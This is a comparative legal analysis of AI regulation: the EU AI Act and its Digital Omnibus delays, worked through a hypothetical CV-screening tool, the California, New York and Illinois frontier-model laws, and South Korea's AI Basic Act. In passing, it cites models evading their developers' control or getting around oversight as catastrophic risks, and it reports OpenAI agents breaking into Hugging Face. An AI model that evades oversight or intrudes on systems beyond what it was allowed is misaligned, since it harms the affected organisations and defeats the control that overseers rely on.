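- to improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- to detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- to do preparatory work for an assessment

However, a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses EU data protection law's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work.

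In recruitment, software that converts every CV to the same layout probably performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that checks past hiring decisions and flags any manager who departed from the usual criteria might fit the third purpose. Software that scores applicants evaluates their personal characteristics, so it is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice.

The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies. Before selling the system, it must write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database, and it must give the assessment to the authorities if they ask. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration duty, but the provider no longer has to summarise in the entry why it considers the system exempt or list the countries where the system is available. This saves providers little work, since they must write the full assessment anyway, and it makes doubtful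 cases harder for outsiders to spot.

### A CV-screening tool made abroad

Selvick, a hypothetical company in country A, makes software that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score. The software runs on a general-purpose model from Norvane. A recruitment agency, also in country A, uses it to fill vacancies for a retailer in Rotterdam. The agency runs the software on its own computers, and the retailer never uses it but receives a list of ten names from the agency each week.

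The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and the scoring is profiling. Selvick is the provider and the agency is the deployer. Neither is in the EU, but Article 2(1)(c) covers both because the retailer uses the tool's output in the Union. Selvick might object that it never intended the output to be used there and didn't know the agency had European clients. Recital 22's narrower wording gives that argument some support, but the article doesn't mention intention.

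Selvick would have to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. It must run a risk management process for as long as the tool is in use, covering the tool's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must reduce the risks through design where technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The data requirements matter especially for a foreign tool. Article 10 requires the training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of where the provider intends the system to be used. If Selvick trained its tool only on hiring records from country A, the tool might undervalue Dutch vocational qualifications. Selvick would have to look for such gaps and address them.

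The tool must also keep automatic logs and come with instructions that state its accuracy and known limits. The agency's staff must be able to understand the scores, overrule them and stop the system. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must be "appropriate", but the Act gives no figures.

Selvick also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for design, testing, data and incidents. Selvick needs information from Norvane to document its tool properly, and Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on what Norvane will supply. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

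Before the tool reaches the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the requirements. Selvick can assess its CV-screening tool itself, without an outside body, because Article 43 prescribes internal control for every Annex III area except biometrics. Selvick then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.

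### Duties that assume an EU market

Several of these duties are difficult to apply to Selvick because they depend on the system entering the EU market. A foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative before making its system available on the Union market. It must also register an Annex III system before placing it on the market or putting it into service, and the Act defines both terms by reference to the Union. Article 73 requires incident reports only from providers of systems "placed on the Union market".

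Selvick's tool stays in country A. On a literal reading, Selvick must make the tool comply with the substantive requirements but doesn't have to appoint anyone in the EU, register the tool or report serious incidents. A court might interpret these duties more broadly to prevent circumvention. Otherwise the regulator might not know the tool exists.

The agency has duties of its own under Article 26. It must follow Selvick's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and make sure the input data it controls is relevant. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and stop using the tool if it has reason to think the tool presents a risk. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them.

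Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private agency that recruits for a retailer doesn't have to do the assessment.

It is unclear whether the retailer counts as a deployer and so has any duties. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system "under its authority", and a company that only receives a list of names probably doesn't. The case for treating the retailer as a deployer would be stronger if it chose the criteria and told the agency how to weight them. If it isn't a deployer, it has no high-risk duties for this tool, and it is the only company that Dutch inspectors can easily reach.

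If Selvick instead sells the retailer a subscription, it places the tool on the EU market and must appoint a representative. The retailer becomes the deployer, and the authorities can order the tool off the market. The applicants face much the same risk either way, but the regulator has much more leverage over a tool on the EU market.

The retailer could also become a provider by accident. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could apply to an employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's original provider would have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many chatbot companies will probably put this restriction in their terms, and the employer would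 then have to comply without their help.

### Who supervises the tool

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online guide to the consolidated Act, lists two rights for people affected by AI systems. They can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, and they can get an explanation of an individual decision based on an Annex III system.

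The Dutch authority could demand Selvick's documentation and the data used to train and test the tool, including through remote access. It could ask for the source code if it needed the code to assess conformity and other checks had proved insufficient. If the authority couldn't get the information it needed about Norvane's model, it could ask the AI Office, which would have 30 days to supply whatever information the Office considered relevant.

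For most breaches by providers and deployers, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. If Selvick is a medium-sized company with a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine is €600,000. A large competitor with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The Dutch authority would still have to collect any fine from Selvick, which has no assets in the EU.

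If Norvane had built the CV-screening tool itself, the AI Office would supervise the tool instead of the Dutch authority. The original Act already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus made these powers exclusive and extended them to cases where the system and model come from different companies in the same corporate group. It also gave the AI Office exclusive powers over AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

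The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system and explain how the system works. It can make a company's promises legally binding, and it can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide annual turnover for each day of non-compliance. Its inspectors can enter the company's premises, but only those "located in the Union".

Having one regulator oversee both the model and the system makes sense for large foreign developers, since a fault in the system may come from the model. But it could also create a bottleneck, because a national authority that suspects a breach in such a system has to ask the AI Office to act and may wait four months to learn whether it will. The European Parliament and Council call for adequate staff and money for the AI Office, but leave the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

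### The full timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table shows when its main rules apply to models and to systems, according to Articles 111 and 113 in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text.

| What starts to apply | Models or systems | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First set of prohibited practices | Systems | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
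| The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including fines | Models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system | Systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Prohibitions on making intimate images of people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Systems | None (new rule) | 2 December 2026 |
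| Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Models | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | Systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for Annex I products | Systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Systems | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Compliance of AI components in the EU's large migration and justice databases, if on the market before 2 August 2027 | Systems | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

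The Digital Omnibus therefore postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months and the Annex I duties by 12, but it didn't postpone any of the rules for models. By December 2026, Norvane has duties for its model and the Commission can fine it for breaking them, but Selvick has no high-risk duties yet for the tool it built on that model.

Article 113 postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and most of companies' duties. The registration and incident-reporting rules are elsewhere in the Act and formally began to apply in August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, so in practice they have nothing to apply to until the postponed classification rules take effect.

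### Products already on the market

Article 111 exempts a high-risk system from the new duties if it was lawfully placed on the market or put into service before the high-risk rules started to apply to its category. The system loses this exemption if its design changes significantly after that date.

The exemption covers a type and model of system. The European Parliament and Council explain that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off, it can keep selling units of the same design. Selvick could therefore sell one subscription in the EU in November 2027 and thousands more in 2029 without complying, as long as the design stayed the same.

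The original cut-off was 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus tied it to the new application dates, so it is now 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. If Selvick sells the same tool directly to private employers in the EU, its position depends on the date of the first sale:

| First sale in the EU | Under the original Act | Under the amended Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Exempt until a significant redesign | Exempt until a significant redesign |
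| October 2027 | Full duties from the first sale | Exempt until a significant redesign |
| January 2028 | Full duties from the first sale | Full duties from the first sale |

If Selvick first sells the tool in October 2027 and redesigns it in June 2029, the tool must meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment, from June 2029. If Selvick never redesigns it, the requirements never apply to the version sold to private customers. A version intended for public authorities, such as a city council's personnel department, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it is never redesigned.

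The cut-off for Annex I products moved even further, by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, although their duties start only 12 months later than planned. Under the original Act, the provider of a diagnostic system first sold in March 2027 would have had to comply from August 2027. Now it can keep selling the system indefinitely under the medical device rules alone, unless it significantly changes the design.

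The exemption will be difficult to apply to software. The concept of further units of the same type suits lifts and scanners, which leave a factory in a fixed form. A cloud service may change every week, and the Act doesn't define a significant change in design. If Norvane withdraws the model behind Selvick's tool and Selvick switches to a newer one, the scores could change for thousands of applicants. That ought to count as a significant change, but a provider will have a reason to argue otherwise. The exemption may also discourage providers from improving an old tool, since a better design could make it subject to the full set of duties.

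To claim the exemption, a provider must show that its system was on the market or in service before the cut-off, and the recital refers to the Union market. A tool that the agency has run only in country A since 2020 might therefore not qualify, even though an identical tool sold in Rotterdam would. The EU legislature probably didn't intend this result.

The Act treats other older products more strictly. General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, whether or not their providers change them. Older systems that generate text, images, audio or video had four extra months to start marking their output. The prohibitions have no exemption for existing products.

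### How the postponement came about

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, less than nine months before the Annex III duties were due to start. Under the proposal, the duties would have begun once the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law dropped this mechanism and made the two dates fixed. This gave companies more certainty, but the rules could no longer start early if the standards were ready sooner.

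The EU's data protection bodies gave a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached an agreement in May. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June in a resolution included in the Council of the EU's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, just before the old dates would have taken effect. Colorado also postponed its law, and South Korea gave companies a grace period.

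The European Parliament and Council say they delayed the rules mainly because the standards setting out how providers can comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products. They argue that keeping the original dates would have raised costs unjustifiably and put the application of the rules at risk.

The argument for postponement is strongest for biometric systems. If no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, a provider of such a system has to use a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. If there were too few of these bodies, a company could be ready to comply but unable to sell its product lawfully. The August 2026 date would then have worked partly as a temporary ban, though lawmakers had not voted for one.

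It is weaker for the CV-screening tool, because Selvick assesses its own compliance and doesn't need a notified body. Selvick might still have to redo its work once the standards arrived, and a small foreign company might decide to leave the EU market instead. But such uncertainty is common with new laws. The Commission could have reduced the uncertainty with common specifications, which Article 41 lets it adopt when standards bodies miss their deadlines, but those were late too.

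One objection to the postponement is that it covers many duties that don't depend on technical standards. Even without a standard, an agency can keep logs, put a trained person in charge, and tell applicants that it is using AI to assess them. The legislature could have kept the 2026 date for these deployer duties and postponed only the technical requirements. Deployers would have needed some help from providers, for example with instructions and logs, but the duty to inform people could have started on its own.

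The new cut-off is a more serious problem. A tool first sold between August 2026 and December 2027 could stay exempt for as long as it is in use, although politicians and companies usually describe the delay as 16 months. This also gives providers a reason to launch products just before the cut-off. The legislature could have kept August 2026 as the cut-off and required everything sold after it to comply by December 2027. It gave existing general-purpose models such a fixed deadline, but didn't explain why high-risk systems should get an open-ended exemption instead.

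In the meantime, EU data protection law applies to job applicants' CVs, and employers are still bound by laws against discrimination. But these laws don't generally require a provider to test its tool before selling it, or to document for a regulator how the tool works. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment will often have to complain without that evidence.

Some delay was justified because so little was ready in 2026, but the legislature made the delay broader than necessary. The fixed dates also don't guarantee that everything will be ready next time. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how to monitor systems after they are sold, only three months before the Annex III duties begin. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same arguments for another postponement.

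### Other changes in the Digital Omnibus

The legislature acted much faster on sexual images. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system for this purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies.

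The Digital Omnibus weakened the duty to train staff in using AI. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, as far as they could. Now they must take measures to support it but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus also lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Selvick would already have had this option as the provider of a high-risk system, and the agency now has it as the deployer.

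The Commission can limit AI Act requirements for medical devices and the other Section A products where a product law already gives equal protection. It must specify these cases by August 2027. This could spare manufacturers from documenting the same risk twice, provided the Commission checks that the two sets of requirements are equivalent.

The Digital Omnibus moved the EU's machinery law from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to AI in factory robots and other machines. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are standards or common specifications for AI under the machinery law, manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards, once those are available, to show that the AI in their machines is safe. If the Commission misses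 the deadline, the machinery law's existing safety rules will still apply to these machines, but without the additions meant to match the AI Act.

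## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, the binding rules written specifically for frontier models come from California, New York and Illinois. Each state has passed a law covering the companies that develop the most capable models, whatever their customers use those models for. Developers must publish a document describing how they manage the worst risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. None of the laws requires a licence or official approval before a model is released.

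California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. He called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois largely modeled their own laws on it.

New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December after the legislature agreed to change it, and amendments in March 2026 replaced its text with one modelled on California's law. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for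 a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also dropped a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been the strongest rule in any of the three laws.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It is the first state law to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

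### What the laws require

The table compares the legislative texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold for a frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
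| Revenue threshold for a "large" developer | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Same | Same, plus a yearly outside audit |
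| Risks from internal use (large developers) | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it happened |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
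| Disclosure statement naming owners and contacts (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |

A catastrophic risk must come from a frontier model doing one of a few listed things. These include giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, also counts, but only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal closely directs a model in attacking a hospital network, the attack therefore seems to fall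 outside the definition, however much damage it does. The EU's Code of Practice does not have this gap, because its signatories must examine offensive cyber capabilities whether or not a human is in charge.

The state definition is geographically wider than the EU's because it doesn't specify where the 50 people or the property must be, whereas the EU's definition of systemic risk requires an impact on the Union market. If a model acting alone brought down a power grid in Brazil, the harm would count in full under California's law.

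The main requirement is a safety framework, which must describe how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The laws don't set a maximum acceptable level of risk, so how strict the framework is depends on the developer. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it can also change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A cautious company that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

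From 2028, the Illinois audit should make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework unnoticed. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks compliance but doesn't certify that a model is safe.

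### Models that never leave the company

All three laws cover a developer's internal use of its own models. The EU's rules mostly cover such use only where there is a connection to the Union market. The developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer also regularly sends the state summaries of its assessments of those risks.

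Officials may not learn much from these summaries. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the California and New York laws call for a review before a company uses a model "extensively" inside the company but don't define the word. States get summaries instead of the underlying test results, and neither law provides for independent verification. The Illinois audit partly makes up for the lack of verification because it covers the duty to send the summaries. New York's disclosure statements identify the developers but not the systems they run internally.

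The duty is to summarise "any assessment", but the laws set no minimum standard for one. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a reporting duty rewards companies for testing less. They also note that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically and mostly by harm that has already occurred, which leaves it doubtful whether OpenAI had to report its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

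Information a state collects may not reach the people at risk. California's officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and Illinois has a similar list of recipients. Neither list mentions foreign governments, and neither state's provision covers the summaries on internal use. New York's office may send both incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities", which could include a foreign regulator. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU can share confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement with it. California would probably have to rely on the federal government to warn another country.

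### A threshold ten times as high

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the figure.

The language model from Norvane, the hypothetical developer in the earlier examples, took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, but only 36% of the states' threshold. If Norvane sells the model in both Paris and Los Angeles, it has systemic-risk duties under EU law but none under the three state laws. The state laws would apply if Norvane trained a model with the same 400 billion parameters on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, or if it used another 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train the existing model further. Further training counts because the states include a developer's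 later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

The laws also divide developers above the compute threshold by revenue. A company with revenue of $500 million or less is still a "frontier developer", so it must publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't need a safety framework, and the penalties for these breaches apply only to large developers. For example, a start-up that used investors' money to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations could fail to report an incident without facing a fine under any of these laws.

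The next table shows how the thresholds and triggers combine once all three state laws fully apply. It assumes that the EU developer hasn't rebutted the presumption of systemic risk.

| Developer and model | EU rules | State laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, $2 billion revenue, on sale everywhere | Systemic-risk duties | None |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $80 million revenue, on sale everywhere | Systemic-risk duties | Transparency and incident reports, but no fines for missing them |
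| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $2 billion revenue, on sale everywhere | Systemic-risk duties | All duties |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $2 billion revenue, used only for the company's own research in Texas | Probably none | On paper, framework and internal-use duties in California and Illinois, but none in New York |

The EU therefore covers more models. The state laws cover fewer developers but can apply to them earlier. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, even if it never releases the model.

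California's legislature chose a high threshold to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged in the same findings that these companies' models might also pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. The drawback of this choice is that California relies on compute more heavily than the EU does, since no state official can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, as the Commission can. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature would then have to pass them.

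### Reaching a developer in another state

California can easily establish jurisdiction over most of the leading American developers, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters there. For developers based elsewhere, California needs some other connection, as do New York and Illinois, and this is usually business in the state. For example, an Illinois court can hear a case against a Texas developer if the company deliberately serves customers in Illinois and the case relates to that business.

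The dormant Commerce Clause is the more difficult limit. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not seriously obstruct that commerce even when Congress has not legislated. A state law that discriminates against businesses from other states is almost always invalid. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 Supreme Court case, even a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

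Companies used to argue that a state also may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* in 2023. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small spaces. Californians eat about 13% of the pork sold in the United States, and nearly all of it comes from other states, so the ban in effect regulated how farmers in states such as Iowa housed their pigs. All nine justices agreed that this effect alone didn't make the law unconstitutional. They split over the *Pike* test, but five voted to dismiss the producers' case.

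*Ross* helps the states a good deal. A Texas company that sells its model in California, much like the Iowa farmer, can comply or stay out of the market. Publishing a framework also costs far less than rebuilding barns, and the three laws treat local and out-of-state developers alike.

The states have a weaker case for regulating internal use. California's pork rule applied only to meat sold in California. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer requires no connection to the state, so as written, a Texas company must send California summaries about a model that no Californian uses. Selling a different model in California would connect the company to the state, but not the conduct being regulated. *Ross* left room for courts to strike down laws that directly regulate transactions elsewhere by people with no connection to the state, so a Texas developer that does no business in California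 would have a strong argument against the requirement.

New York's law applies only to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit may help the law survive legal challenges. A developer can therefore keep an unreleased model outside the law by doing all work on it outside New York. Illinois's law has similar wording, but only for its disclosure statement.

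The constitutional limits are, if anything, tighter for developers in other countries, because courts are wary of states interfering with foreign commerce and diplomacy. A state would also find it hard to collect a penalty from a developer with no assets in the United States. The penalties are small in any case, since $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large". The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

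### The federal government's attempts to displace state law

Congress could settle these questions by passing a federal statute that overrides, or pre-empts, the state laws. An early attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. The order didn't cancel any state law, because only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress has given it, can do that. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, during what Morrison Foerster's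 *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* calls an "ongoing debate over federal and state authority".

The order singled out Colorado, whose use-based law of 2024 required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. The legislature postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. In May, before the law took effect, the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and mainly gives people notice of automated decisions, an explanation when the result goes against them, and a chance to ask for human review.

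Two later drafts in Congress offered federal rules in exchange for pre-emption. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a House draft that would override state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording seems to fit SB 53 and its two successors quite closely. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

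A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but it would go further by giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according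 to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, but it originally had no deadlines.

The White House published dates on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
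- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires an audit. But the Accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. A company that misses the Illinois deadline can be fined, while the White House deadline is a voluntary pledge to an administration that prefers not to regulate the companies. The Accord also applies only to its signatories, which do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

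The Accord doesn't displace the state laws either. Each of the three lets a state agency accept compliance with equivalent federal rules. In California and New York this covers only incident reporting, and New York still requires copies of the reports. In Illinois it covers the whole Act, but only if the federal rules require both incident reports and independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. Those rules could be in a guidance document rather than a statute, so the White House could in theory build on the Accord to produce a document that qualifies. The Accord's voluntary promise to hire an auditor falls well short of equivalent federal rules.

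### One national rule or several state laws

Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. Supporters of a single national rule argue that separate state regulation makes little sense when a developer releases the same model in all 50 states. Another argument is based on democracy, because a law passed in California can shape products for Texans who had no vote on it.

The argument that differing state laws raise compliance costs is fairly weak for these three, because their main definitions are worded almost identically. A developer could satisfy all three by reporting incidents within 72 hours, hiring the auditor that Illinois requires, and filing disclosure statements in two states. Costs would grow if other states chose different thresholds or required incompatible safety tests.

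The stronger argument for federal law is that the federal government is better equipped than the states. Arnold and Llerena expect it to take the lead when a model threatens national security, because states often lack the money, expertise and political standing. An emergency management agency in Illinois can receive a summary about an unreleased model that is good at hacking, but it has no intelligence service to help it check the summary and no authority to negotiate with other countries. Federal law could also cover a developer's internal models anywhere in the United States without the doubts that *Ross* leaves open.

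Defenders of the state laws can answer that this federal law doesn't exist yet. If a court struck down the state laws, or a moratorium blocked them without replacing them, no statute would require the largest American developers to publish a safety framework or report a developing catastrophe. States can also test policies that Congress hasn't agreed on, and the Illinois audit requirement will give federal legislators some evidence about whether outside auditors find anything useful.

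A national rule would be better than three state ones if it were at least as strong. The Senate draft might be, since it includes a power to block releases, which no state has. The House draft is harder to judge because it would suspend the states' rules for three years in exchange for similar federal duties. Congress could avoid this trade by setting a minimum standard and letting states add to it, though companies would lose some of the uniformity they want.

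## South Korea's AI Basic Act

Like the EU, South Korea regulates both sensitive uses of AI and very large models in a single statute, but it claims authority over foreign companies on broader grounds. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, in December 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. An enforcement decree sets the numerical thresholds, and ministry guidelines explain the duties.

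Much of the Act promotes the AI industry. The official English list of its articles (Korea Legislation Research Institute [KLRI], 2026) includes support for start-ups, data centres and research institutes. Articles 31 to 36 contain the main duties of companies. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, explains that these duties apply to firms that develop AI and to firms that build products or services on a developer's AI. "Users", who receive those products or services, have no duties. An employer that subscribes to a CV-screening tool would therefore probably have no duties in Korea, although the EU would treat it as a deployer.

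### High-impact uses

High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that operate in a listed field. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives ten fields:

- energy supply
- drinking water production
- health care services
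- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on qualifications
- student assessment from early childhood to secondary school

The Korean government can add fields to its list by decree, while the EU would need new legislation to add an area to Annex III. The Korean list is narrower in places, since it includes marking in schools but doesn't mention universities. A system in a listed field must also be capable of a significant impact to count as high-impact, whereas the EU treats a listed use as high-risk unless the provider can justify an exception.

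A company must check whether its system is high-impact before offering it, and can ask the ministry to confirm the answer. If the system is high-impact, Shin & Kim list these duties:

- tell users in advance that the product relies on high-impact AI
- run a risk management plan
- prepare a plan for explaining how the AI works
- adopt measures to protect users
- put people in charge of supervising the system
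- keep records of the safety measures for five years

The company must also publish the main points, with the supervisors' names and contact details, though it can leave out trade secrets. The ministry's guidelines require it to explain outputs only as far as technically feasible, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released high-impact artificial intelligence operator obligations guidelines*. An assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights is optional, but public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have one.

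If Selvick, the hypothetical maker of the CV-screening tool, sold it in Seoul, the company would already have these duties. The equivalent EU duties don't start until December 2027, but they are heavier, because Selvick would also have to complete a conformity assessment and register the tool.

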